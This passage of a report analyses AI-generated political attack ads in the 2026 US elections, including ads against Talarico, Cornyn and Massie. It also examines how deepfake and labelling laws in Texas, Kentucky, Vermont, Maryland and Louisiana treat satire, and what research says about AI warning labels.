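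Crockett's campaign criticised the ad for attacking her bipartisanship, "something that most voters appreciate", but did not object to the fakery. Cornyn's campaign soon used the same methods. On 21 January it posted an unlabelled AI video portraying another rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", and it later showed Paxton at a "Love Shack" with his alleged mistresses.

The dance ad has a good claim to be satire. It takes Cornyn's figure of speech literally, as the Montana mailer did with petrol that cost an arm and a leg, and the dancers move unnaturally among people without faces. The Dallas Observer found it hard to believe that anyone could be fooled. But Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people mistake parody for the real thing because they are scrolling quickly, and that the makers are often happy when they do. A voter who took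 these scenes for real would still learn little that was false about the issue Paxton raised, because Cornyn and Crockett did work together and praise each other for it.

### Talarico's own words

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released its video on 11 March. It targeted James Talarico, a state representative who had just beaten Crockett for the Democratic nomination. For more than a minute of the 85-second ad, a lifelike AI copy of Talarico talks to the camera and reads out old social media posts with evident pride.

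Talarico wrote the posts. One from 2013 recalls a Planned Parenthood march he attended as a teenager, and the others, from 2021, are about race, religion and transgender Texans. But there is no evidence that he made the remarks that the ad's copy of him makes between posts. In the transcript published by the NRSC, the copy says "So true, so true" after one post and "Should have been a preacher" after another.

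A narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for almost the whole ad, but Dale found them faint and very small while the copy was speaking. They were slightly larger for about three seconds near the start and for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, missed the notice the first time he watched.

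A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "these are Talarico's real words" and that the NRSC had only used a modern tool to visualise them. The person had no comment on the added remarks. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, accused Republicans of making deepfakes "to mislead Texans". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the notice "all but invisible" in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* and likened it to an admission of wrongdoing. Democratic Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey called for national protections.

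### Deception, dramatisation or satire?

Dramatisation is a fair description of how the ad presents the posts themselves. Campaigns have long hired actors to read their opponents' words in an unflattering voice, and a voter who watched this ad would get an accurate idea of what Talarico had written. FIRE and TechFreedom used almost the same example against California's platform law.

Farid replies that a post "lands differently" when viewers see the candidate read it. He has a point, because viewers who hear an actor's voice know that somebody else is speaking. A copy of Talarico's own face and voice suggests that he chose to read these posts aloud in 2026 and is still delighted with them, which the posts themselves don't show. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* argues that the video was meant to make a man who comes across as normal seem subtly "off", rather than to debate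 his ideas.

The NRSC's "real words" defence does not cover the added remarks, though they could still be satire. Someone who sighs over the beauty of his own tweets is a stock comic figure, and an impressionist who did the same routine on television would need no label. But viewers can see that an impressionist is not the candidate. In this ad, they have to infer the joke from lines that are only mildly ridiculous and that a real politician might plausibly say.

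The ad is a dramatisation with some invented lines, which mislead anyone who doesn't recognise them as mockery. The NRSC could have avoided most of the problem by leaving those lines out and making the notice readable.

The sharpest distortion was leaving out one adjective. This changed the meaning of Talarico's post more than the cloned voice did, but it did not require AI, and no deepfake law would apply to it. As the ad has him read it, the post calls "radicalized white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat. A second voice then repeats only "White men", and the NRSC's press release likewise says he called white men the greatest threat.

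Later ads against Talarico moved further from his words. In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026) pointed out in the PolitiFact fact-check *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. The song is easier to recognise as parody than the NRSC's video but less accurate about his views. In September Paxton, by then the Republican nominee, released a deepfake of Talarico delivering an invented sermon, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*.

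### The Texas ban

The 2019 ban is in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. A person commits the offence by doing all of the following:

- creating a video, "with the intent to deceive", that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality";
- causing its publication or distribution "within 30 days of an election";
- intending to injure a candidate or influence the result.

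Without an exemption for satire, a case would depend on whether the ad was intended to deceive. A clear label would be good evidence that it wasn't, though a disclaimer is not a defence in itself. Paxton could point to his notice and the faceless dancers, and the NRSC to the narrator and the corner text. But a prosecutor would ask the NRSC why the text was faintest while the fake Talarico was speaking.

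A prosecutor would not have got that far, because neither ad came out in the election window. The primary was on 3 March, so the window opened on 1 February, about two weeks after Paxton's ad. The NRSC released its video on 11 March, more than two months before the late-May runoff and nearly eight months before the general election. Reporters and campaigns treat the window as the month before a vote, although the statute's phrase, "within 30 days of" an election, could also cover the NRSC video, which came out eight days after the primary. Talarico had already won by then. A campaign that kept distributing an old video during the month before a vote would run a greater risk.

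The offence also requires the same person to create the video and cause its publication, so a campaign that commissions one from a studio could deny having created anything. Talarico himself had tried to fix this in 2025 with *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake and removed the 30-day limit. The bill did not become law. If it had, the NRSC's timing would have been no defence, though the committee could still have argued that it was not a Texas candidate and that Texas law did not govern the race.

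### Can a state regulate ads about federal candidates?

News reports often describe the Texas ban as if it applied to the Senate race. KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026), which is illustrated with an AI image of Talarico from an attack ad, describes such ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election. In the Senate race, they were probably legal in those 30 days too, because the deepfake offence is in Title 15 of the Election Code. Under the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*, that title "does not apply to a candidate" for federal office. The Texas Ethics Commission has a similar rule for the laws it administers. FOX 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* correspondingly reports that the ban covers only state races.

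That is the most likely reading, though the text is not entirely clear. Paxton was a candidate for federal office, so the exclusion plainly protected him. The NRSC and Citizens for Sanity were not candidates, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion covers what federal candidates do and not what other groups do to them. But it would be strange if a party committee could be prosecuted for an ad that the candidate could publish freely, and judges usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

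Laws in other states cover federal races, as Michigan's labelling rule appears to, but federal campaign finance law may override them. It supersedes state law "with respect to election to Federal office", though Federal Election Commission regulations leave some subjects to the states, including voting fraud and similar offences. A state would argue that a ban on deceptive deepfakes falls within those subjects. An ad's sponsor would answer that federal law already sets out which notices a federal campaign ad must carry, and that a state cannot add another. The sponsor's argument seems stronger against a labelling rule than against a ban limited to real deception. No court appears to have decided whether federal law overrides a state deepfake law in this way.

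The best-funded ads tend to be about Congress, so a state legislature can pass a strict law and still have no power over the deepfakes its voters see most often.

### Dan Patrick's ads and the fate of a neighbouring law

The Texas ban got something like a test in September, when Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over two AI attack ads by the incumbent, Dan Patrick (Freemon and Dial, 2026, *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*). Patrick presides over the Senate, where Phelan's disclaimer bill had died the year before. His camp called the ads obvious parodies (Leggio, 2026, *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal*).

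Under the Texas ban, that defence has to mean that Patrick did not intend to deceive anyone. He also had a simpler defence based on timing. Goodwin's complaint was public by 22 September, but the window for the 3 November election did not open until 4 October. Unless the campaign kept running the ads after the window opened, the ban did not apply to them, however convincing they were. There is no sign that anyone charged Patrick, and no prosecution under the 2019 ban has come to light.

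No court appears to have ruled on the ban either, but a decision about the subsection next to it suggests the ban might not survive a challenge. That subsection, the "true source" law, made it a crime to misrepresent who had sent a campaign message, so it would have fit Pratt's fake Bass attack ad better than any deepfake law. Prosecutors used it against John Stafford, a Democratic activist whom they accused of sending text messages in the name of Republican candidates in a local race. In 2024, the state's highest criminal court held that the provision violated the First Amendment, as the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) explains.

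The state argued that the law prohibited only misidentification. A lower court disagreed, objecting that the restrictions were "not limited to communications that are false", as the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024) summarised it. FIRE used the lower court's decision to argue that newer Texas bills against AI election content would also fail.

The deepfake ban is narrower than the law struck down in *Stafford*, because it covers only video, applies only within 30 days of an election and requires an intent to deceive. A state judge could uphold it for those reasons, particularly in a case involving a fake confession released the weekend before a vote. But the ban has the same broad purpose element, intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. It is also a criminal law about political speech, and it requires no proof that anyone believed the video. After *Stafford*, a Texas prosecutor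 would have good reason not to bring a case over a parody.

### The Massie "throuple"

The third ad came from MAGA KY, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it acts independently of candidates). It was on air by 4 May, about two weeks before the Republican primary in Kentucky's Fourth Congressional District. Representative Thomas Massie had angered Donald Trump by opposing his tax bill and war with Iran and by supporting the release of the Epstein files. Trump endorsed Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL.

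An attack ad in Northern Kentucky's Republican primary begins with the narrator saying, "Thomas Massie, caught in a throuple in Washington." The ad depicts a three-person romance between Massie, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known progressive Democrats in the House. Fake security-camera footage and tabloid-style photographs show Massie dining with them, holding their hands and checking into a hotel. White text at the bottom reads, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence," according to WVXU's *AI deepfake ads attack Massie and Gallrein in Northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

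That notice is the closest the sponsor has come to defending the ad publicly. Massie called the ad "disgusting and defamatory", according to WUKY's *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'* (2026). He also called it an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists and would think they were seeing a real date. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, urged him to sue and said the ad violated the federal Take It Down Act. The Act's ban covers intimate images, and a picture of colleagues holding hands in a hotel lobby almost certainly doesn't count as one.

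Anyone defending the ad as satire would begin with how unlikely the story is. Massie is a conservative with a libertarian streak, and Kentucky Republicans would hardly expect him to have a secret affair with two left-wing congresswomen at once. The narrator also explains the metaphor, saying "This is worse than adultery" and then charging that Massie had betrayed Trump and Kentucky conservatives (Washington Times, 2026). On that reading, the affair is a comic picture of disloyalty, just as the dance was of bipartisanship. The notice also uses the word "satirical". In *Hustler*, the Supreme Court protected a much cruder sexual joke about Jerry Falwell.

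One argument against calling the ad satire is that it imitates the security footage and tabloid photographs that expose real affairs. Politicians do have affairs, sometimes surprising ones, so a reasonable viewer could believe that Massie did. Someone watching with the sound off would see him and two women at a hotel desk and could miss the metaphor. The mock ad in *Hustler* had no footage, and a jury found it unbelievable, but no jury has made that finding about the Massie ad.

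Massie said the ad was so ridiculous that it could backfire, but he also warned that people would believe it. These statements are compatible if he had different viewers in mind. A 17-year-old who wrote about the ad for The Fulcrum thought it looked so ridiculous that they "could not tell at first" whether its makers meant it seriously. Being unsure of the makers' intent is different from believing the affair was real, and it would not count under a reasonable-viewer test.

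Massie lost on 19 May with 45 per cent of the vote. In an interview afterwards, he said the video had been "very effective on the boomers" (TheWrap, *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign*). He gave no evidence for this, and he also blamed spending of up to $25 million against him. Trump's endorsement of his opponent is another obvious explanation.

Researchers gave the Washington Times some reasons to take his worry seriously. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu of the University of Florida said that ageing brains process smooth AI images easily, which can make the images seem authentic, and that repetition strengthens the effect. Guilherme Ramos, who co-wrote a study of how older adults share false news, put more weight on partisanship. Older people in his study were more likely to share stories that suited their side, which they could do without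 believing them. The study used written news stories, and none of the three researchers had tested the Massie ad.

Kentucky 4th PAC, a group supporting Massie, had released an ad showing Gallrein running from a battlefield while Trump fired at the enemy from a foxhole. The ad had no apparent AI notice. Its footage was more plainly absurd than the hotel scenes, since nobody could think that Trump had fought beside Gallrein. But people could believe its accusation that Gallrein, a decorated veteran, was a coward. A retired colonel speaking for Gallrein's side called the ad a "Disneyland AI cartoon" and also a lie.

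The Massie ad is closer to the reverse. The footage is realistic, the literal charge is outlandish, and the intended charge, that he had sided with the left against Trump, is a matter of opinion. The ad is satire, but it is less obviously a joke than Spencer Pratt's Batman ad because only the words mark it as one. If voters missed the words, the ad harmed Massie much more than two minutes of dancing could have harmed Cornyn.

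### Why Kentucky's law was little help

Kentucky passed its law in March 2025. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, a candidate can ask a court to order an ad's sponsor to add a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. The candidate has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the ad uses synthetic media. The court cannot use this law to take the ad down, and penalties apply only to a sponsor who disobeys the order.

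When reporters asked about the ads, a spokesperson for the state attorney general, Russell Coleman, said that campaigns could file a civil complaint in their circuit court. It would probably have failed. The obstacles are in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for chapter*:

- **The office.** The law covers ads about candidates for "state, county, city, or district office". Massie could argue that a congressional district is a district, but the list reads like a list of offices within Kentucky.
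- **The sponsor.** The definition leaves out independent expenditures, the usual category for super PAC ads that urge voters to reject a candidate.
- **The technology.** The law covers recordings manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques", an older method that most current video generators don't use. The statute's own definition of the term is loose enough that a judge might include them anyway.
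- **The original.** Like California's AB 972, the law compares the fake with an "unaltered, original version", which a wholly generated hotel scene does not have.

The hotel ad ran in early May, within the window that opened on 4 April, 45 days before the primary.

Even if Massie had overcome all of this, he would have had to contend with the ad's label. A clear disclosure is a defence, and labelled content falls outside the definition of synthetic media. He would have had to argue that the white letters were too small for viewers to notice, and if he had won, the result would have been larger letters. The notice also included the word "satirical", but the law does not mention satire, so only the words "created with artificial intelligence" could protect the sponsor. The ad against Gallrein had no label, so he would have had a better argument on that point, but he would have met the same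 objections about federal office and independent spending.

No one appears to have sued under the law or challenged it, possibly because it requires so little of sponsors. The Kentucky General Assembly amended it effective 15 July 2026, but only to add that a station or website that alters an ad is liable if it meant "to deceive or mislead". The amendment did not close the gaps that would have defeated a suit by Massie.

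### Stations that carry the ads

A television station's duties depend on who bought the airtime. Section 315 of the federal Communications Act forbids a station from censoring an ad by a legally qualified candidate, and the Supreme Court held in 1959 that a station cannot be liable for libel in material it has no power to refuse. If Paxton had bought time for the dance ad in his own name, a Texas station could not have cut the dancing or rejected the ad as misleading. Kentucky's law explicitly exempts broadcasts under Section 315, and in most other cases the sponsor, not the station, is responsible.

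Neither the NRSC nor MAGA KY is a candidate, so stations may refuse their ads and, if they accept them, do not have the immunity they have for candidates' ads. Candidates therefore write to stations to object. Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky, threatened in March 2026 to sue stations over a PAC's immigration ad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart ‘patently false’ Kentucky Senate ad* (2026). When a Wisconsin candidate sued a PAC and seven media organisations, a former Federal Election Commission lawyer told WPR that such suits are rare and nearly always fail.

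The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2010) advises stations that receive such a letter to send it to the sponsor and ask for proof of the ad's claims. Stations generally need to consider pulling an ad only if it may be defamatory, and the firm's examples of defamation include false allegations of "immoral conduct". A false report of an affair could qualify, though a dispute about a vote or policy usually doesn't. A letter might therefore have served Massie better than Kentucky's deepfake law, because it could have led stations to drop the ad. MAGA KY would have answered that nobody was alleging an affair, and a cautious station would have had to decide within days whether the ad was a joke.

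## Louisiana, Maryland and Vermont: laws written after the first court rulings

Texas and Kentucky passed their laws before any court had permanently blocked a state election deepfake law. Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed new ones in 2026, after Judge Mendez's August 2025 ruling against California's AB 2839. Vermont's legislators discussed that ruling and rewrote their bill several times, though they did not always follow it. No similar discussion is known in Maryland or Louisiana.

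### How Vermont's bill changed

Senator Ruth Hardy introduced Vermont's bill, S.23, in January 2025. She wanted to avoid a blanket ban, according to VTDigger's *Senate bill would regulate use of deepfakes in leadup to Vermont elections* (2025), so the bill required a label on deceptive fakes. Judge Mendez had already blocked most of California's AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction, and Rik Sehgal, a lawyer for the Vermont legislature, warned senators at a hearing that the judge had also found California's label "burdensome". At the same hearing, the senators tried to tell AI-generated faces from real ones and got one right in five attempts, according to the Addison Independent's *Vermont would take 'first logical step' with new AI bill*.

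Despite Sehgal's warning, the Senate passed a bill with California's rule on the size of the lettering. The successive versions in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025) show that the House then made four changes that helped satirists:

- the notice had only to be easy for an average viewer to read;
- a distributor had to know that the media were deceptive, whereas the Senate's version also covered people who "should have known";
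- the law covered only fakes of political candidates;
- the satire exemption protected anyone who "produces or distributes" satire, whereas the Senate's version protected only the producer.

The last change matters for people like Mary Franson, the Minnesota legislator who shared the Kamala Harris parody but did not make it.

The House committee finished its work in May 2025, three months before Mendez's final ruling. Members' worries about free speech influenced that work, and the earlier injunction may have too. Representative Chea Waters Evans later told senators that her House colleagues had thought the Senate's version was too broad to survive a court challenge. She also mentioned President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which she feared could cost Vermont federal broadband money.

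### What senators did with the ruling

The Senate committee took up the House's version in January 2026. By then it had a copy of the August ruling in favor of Christopher Kohls, represented by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, and the other plaintiffs. On 16 January Sehgal read parts of the ruling aloud, including Mendez's suggestions for a narrower law, such as limiting lawsuits to candidates the speech had actually harmed.

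The committee had a draft that would broaden the bill by replacing "political candidate" with "individual", because senators were worried about fakes of popular people not on the ballot, such as Bernie Sanders or Arnold Schwarzenegger. A senator asked whether this would make the bill less constitutional, and Sehgal said he thought it would, according to the machine transcript published by Golden Dome VT (2026). He added that Mendez was only one trial judge. The committee kept the broader definition.

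Sehgal told Senator Tanya Vyhovsky, who would have preferred a ban, that he knew of challenges only to California's and Minnesota's laws. She then asked why Vermont should worry so much if nobody had challenged the other states' laws. The Babylon Bee had been suing Hawaii over its law since June 2025. Judge Park struck down that law on 30 January, but when negotiators from the two chambers met four days later, Sehgal still described the California ruling as the only court decision he had for guidance.

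The senators' draft also narrowed the bill in one respect. The House's version had covered any realistic fake of a candidate that attempted to "unduly influence" an election. The Senate's version covered such a fake only if it also provided "materially false information to voters." Vyhovsky argued that this requirement and the satire exemption would limit the broader definition.

The negotiators ended up combining the two approaches. The final text, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), covers media that a reasonable person would take for a realistic representation of either:

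- a political candidate, if it injures a candidate's reputation;
- any individual, if it attempts to unduly influence an election by giving voters materially false information.

The law does not settle whether a fake endorsement counts as materially false. Sehgal told senators that a fake Sanders calling someone a good candidate would be expressing an opinion, which is neither true nor false. One senator replied that a fake endorsement is false because the endorsement never happened.

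### The label and the final Vermont law

The negotiators also compared labels from other states and rejected Colorado's, which says that the media depict speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Montana uses the same phrase, and Dan Bartel's lawyers objected that it casts doubt on true claims in an ad. According to Golden Dome VT's transcript of the meeting, the negotiators preferred New Hampshire's wording because it was plainer. Vermont's notice must state that someone made or altered the media with digital technology, and that the speech or conduct shown "did not occur".

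This is an improvement, although it could still mislead voters in a case like the Republican ad where an AI copy of James Talarico read out his old posts. Talarico wrote the posts but never read them aloud for that video, and a voter who saw Vermont's notice might conclude that he hadn't written them either.

Governor Phil Scott signed the bill on 5 March 2026, and it took effect immediately. It applies during the 90 days before an election. The fine for a knowing and intentional violation is up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years. Intent to cause violence or bodily harm raises those limits to $5,000 and $15,000.

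VPIRG, a Vermont advocacy group that testified on the bill, says in its statement *S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* that "any campaign media" with AI-generated content must now carry a disclosure during the window. This description is too broad because the law covers only deceptive media and exempts satire. Falko Schilling of the American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont testified in April 2025, shortly before the House narrowed the bill. The Vermont General Assembly's record, *S.23 (Act 75)* (2026), lists him as a witness but doesn't give his position.

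### Maryland's ban

Maryland's Senate Bill 141 became chapter 444 of the state's 2026 laws. Its sponsors filed it in July 2025, six weeks before Mendez's final ruling. The Senate passed an early version by 44 votes to 0, but support fell after the House amended it. The two chambers agreed on a final text on 13 April and passed it by 28 to 4 in the Senate and 85 to 38 in the House. The law took effect on 1 June.

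The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) defines a deepfake as a realistic but false depiction of a person, made with AI or other digital technology, that an ordinary person would take for a real image or recording. Creating, using or disseminating one is a crime if all of these conditions apply:

- the person acts knowingly or with reckless disregard;
- the deepfake is used "to produce materially false information";
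- the person intends to influence a vote, misrepresent how an election works, or affect whether someone signs a ballot petition;
- the deepfake causes, or the person intends it to cause, harm to a voter, a potential voter or a petition.

A conviction can bring five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The ban applies all year, and the law does not make labelling a defence. A prominent label might still help a defendant, because an ordinary person who read it would be less likely to mistake the video for a real recording. The Eighth Circuit used similar reasoning about parody labels in Minnesota.

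Cheryl Kagan's *Slate of Maryland election reform bills set to go into law*, a news report that one of the bill's sponsors reposted, describes the law as criminalising the use of deepfakes to spread election misinformation. Maryland defines that term as incorrect or misleading information about voting procedures, results or rights. After the Senate's first vote, legislators extended the ban to false information meant to influence a vote for or against a candidate, so it can apply to an attack ad unrelated to voting procedures.

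The same law requires the state's elections administrator to publish a correction after a credible report of election misinformation. Mendez and Park recommended this kind of counter-speech. The requirement could also hurt Maryland in court, since a challenger could ask why the state needs to imprison people for falsehoods it can correct.

The administrator can also ask a court to order misinformation taken down, but cannot do so by suing a platform over its users' posts. Satire is exempt from the criminal ban but not from these orders. A joke video in which a candidate tells the other party's supporters to vote on Wednesday might be safe from prosecution but still subject to a takedown order.

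### Louisiana's label

Louisiana's law requires a label and has no satire exemption. Representative Mandie Landry filed the bill in February 2026, and a House committee approved it 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *LA HB459* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 806* (2026) applies to communications that expressly support or oppose a candidate or that can only reasonably be understood as an appeal for votes. It has no fixed election window, but closeness to an election is relevant in deciding whether a message is such an appeal. An ad that uses AI to portray a candidate needs "a clear and understandable disclosure" if it falsely appears to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record of what the candidate said or did, and also falsely appears to "replace an individual's likeness" with the candidate's.

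The second condition fits a video that puts a candidate's face on another person's body. It may not cover a wholly generated video, which has no other person in it to replace, or a voice clone added to real footage of the candidate, which doesn't replace anyone's likeness. A prosecutor could argue that the legislature meant to include both, since its findings mention a candidate's "image, likeness, or voice". But courts usually read criminal laws narrowly, so some of the most convincing fakes may not need a label. The law firm Phelps Dunbar's summary, *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), leaves out this condition, which makes the law sound broader than it is.

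A violation is punishable if the person intended to injure a candidate's reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". The maximum penalty is a $2,000 fine and two years in prison, with or without hard labour. Axios' *Political campaigns will need to disclose deepfakes* (2026) mentions only the fine, and notes that AI-manipulated content had been an issue in the state's recent Senate primary. The new law would not have applied to that race, because its definition of a candidate excludes people running for federal office.

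A separate Louisiana law, Act 559, requires campaign calls that use AI to imitate a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start. Its definition of a public figure includes federal officials. A campaign call in a US senator's cloned voice may therefore need a disclosure, even though a fake video of the same senator running for re-election does not.

### The satire clauses compared

| State | Satire clause | Must realistic satire carry a label? | Main limit on the law's use against satire |
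|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | None | Yes, if it meets the definition of a covered ad | A reasonable observer must believe it |
| Maryland | The ban does not apply to "a deepfake that is satire or parody" | No | The exemption, which does not limit takedown orders over voting misinformation |
| Vermont | The label rule does not apply to anyone who "produces or distributes" satire or parody | No | The exemption, which covers people who share satire as well as its makers |

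Vermont's and Maryland's exemptions protect satire even when it fools people, because both apply to media that have already met the law's definition of a deceptive fake, while Louisiana protects only satire that people would not believe. In Vermont or Maryland, Kohls could rely on the exemption for his Harris parody even if some viewers believed it. If he made a similar video about a candidate for governor of Louisiana, he would have to argue that no reasonable observer would believe it, or that an imitation of the candidate's voice did not replace anyone's likeness.

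Neither Vermont nor Maryland defines satire or parody, so what happened in Montana with the flag mailers could happen in either state. Vermont's attorney general and county prosecutors can demand documents and sworn answers from anyone they have reason to believe has broken the law. They could therefore start investigating a video they thought was deceptive before a court had decided whether it was satire. Anyone who receives such a demand can ask a judge to intervene, and the law gives these requests priority, but a small-scale satirist might still need a lawyer.

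### How the laws fare against earlier objections

Judges in California and Montana found viewpoint discrimination because the states' laws treated fakes that hurt candidates more harshly than fakes that helped them. Half of Vermont's definition has the same weakness, since it covers fakes that injure a candidate's reputation but not fakes that improve it. The other half covers materially false information whichever candidate it helps. The viewpoint objection is in the ruling that the Vermont committee had, but Sehgal did not read that part aloud on 16 January.

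Louisiana requires a label on flattering fakes too, but its penalty clause refers to injuring a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceiving a voter. Montana's law had nearly the same wording. Maryland has the best answer to the objection, because its ban covers attempts to win votes "for or against" a candidate. That could matter in court because the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled against a law on "derogatory reports" about candidates in 2023, in a decision Mendez cited.

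Vermont and Maryland do not require a label on satire. Vermont still requires one on serious deceptive ads, which a campaign could object to as compelled speech. Louisiana's law is more open to that objection because Judge Park's reasons for rejecting Hawaii's label on satire did not depend on the label's size. However, Louisiana's notice only has to state that the ad was made with AI, while Hawaii's also had to state that the events never happened.

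Maryland's law is the least clear about what counts as harm. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, points out in an article carried by the Kansas Press Association that misleading voters about a candidate does not necessarily cause the harm that Maryland requires. If deceiving a voter counts as harm, the requirement adds little, because producing materially false information is already part of the offence. If it doesn't, prosecutors may have to show something like a lost vote, and the ban would seldom apply to a fake confession by a candidate. Violators can face five years in prison, so the law should make clear which reading is right.

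Vermont's law covers media that injure a person's reputation, which is a clearer standard than California's, which covered media "reasonably likely" to do so. But its phrase "unduly influence" is vague, and requiring materially false information only partly solves the problem. Louisiana's law doesn't require any harm, which avoids the argument about what harm means but invites the objection that the state is punishing speech that hurt nobody.

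All three states avoided California's mistake of letting almost anyone who saw a video sue. In Vermont, the misrepresented candidate is the only private person who can seek an injunction under the law, though the attorney general and local prosecutors can also act. In Maryland and Louisiana, only the state can enforce the ban. This protects satirists from lawsuits by offended viewers, but both states, unlike California, can imprison violators.

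There was no sign of a lawsuit against any of the three laws by early December 2026. Louisiana's law looks the easiest for a satirist to challenge because it requires a label on realistic satire and makes violations punishable by prison. The state next elects a governor and legislature in 2027, and a satirist who plans to mock the candidates could sue before then.

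## What is known about warning labels and AI parody

Legislators writing these laws had to guess how voters would react to a fake video and to a label on it, and the court cases depended on the same guesses. States argued that fakes mislead voters and that labels help, while satirists argued that labels ruin jokes. The best evidence is on whether labels reduce belief in the content, though most of it comes from material that wasn't meant to be funny.

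### How common AI ads were in 2026

By 4 September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Sixty-nine per cent of the ads had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 per cent of the spending, so sponsors spent more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one.

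In its first count, reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the Wesleyan Media Project had found only 33 AI-generated ads by May. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the project's October update, which found ads in 34 states. The project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 campaign.

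| Wesleyan count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% | 81% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published a week after the election, gave the highest total so far and attributed 90 per cent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck took the figures from a Poynter report and did not say who did the counting, so the figures may not be comparable with Wesleyan's.

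The share of ads with a label fell at each Wesleyan count. Going by these percentages, only about 8 or 9 of the 56 ads added between September and mid-October had a label. Some of the fall may be due to how the project finds ads. It follows news reports, searches for ads with AI disclaimers and has its staff watch for AI visuals. Searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easy to find from the start, while the staff may have become better at spotting unlabelled ones. The true share with a label is probably below 27 per cent, because the count misses unlabelled ads that nobody recognises as AI.

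These figures are weak evidence of deception. The project counts paid ads on broadcast television, streaming services and the internet, and it includes any known use of AI visuals as well as deepfakes. An ad with an AI-made sunset therefore counts the same as one that shows a candidate saying something they never said. Stefani Langehennig notes in her article for the Kansas Press Association that the September count does not establish how many ads broke a law or misled anyone. Many of the unlabelled ads may not have needed a label, because they concerned federal candidates or ran in states without a law. The count also does not separate parody from other ads, and it probably misses free posts on X, such as the Batman video.

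### Spotting AI and getting the joke

More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). A state could cite that as a reason to require labels, but confidence is only a rough guide to ability, and detecting AI is a different skill from recognising satire. A viewer might think an actor is playing Gavin Newsom in the Batman video and still understand that it is a joke, while another might know that AI made the hotel footage of Thomas Massie and still take it as a reconstruction of a real affair.

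The judges had mostly anecdotes about whether satire fools people. Some readers had taken Babylon Bee headlines for news, but that doesn't prove a reasonable reader would. A survey would have given the Eighth Circuit better evidence than the reactions of two politicians. It could have shown people the Kamala Harris parody, with and without its title, and asked whether she had said those words.

In a survey that the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation released in October 2026, 95 per cent of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Eighty-four per cent objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Taken literally, the first result means that almost all likely voters would find the Star Wars video of Karen Bass unacceptable. But the question as Greenwood reports it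 does not mention jokes, and the association's Julie Sweet summed up voters' message as "Don't use AI to deceive me". Respondents may well have been thinking of serious fakes.

### How much a label lowers belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. For some participants, the post had a label, which was a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, then did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed its claims.

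Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The average person who saw a label had roughly the same level of belief as someone at the 41st percentile among those who saw none. The effect is real but modest, as the researchers acknowledge.

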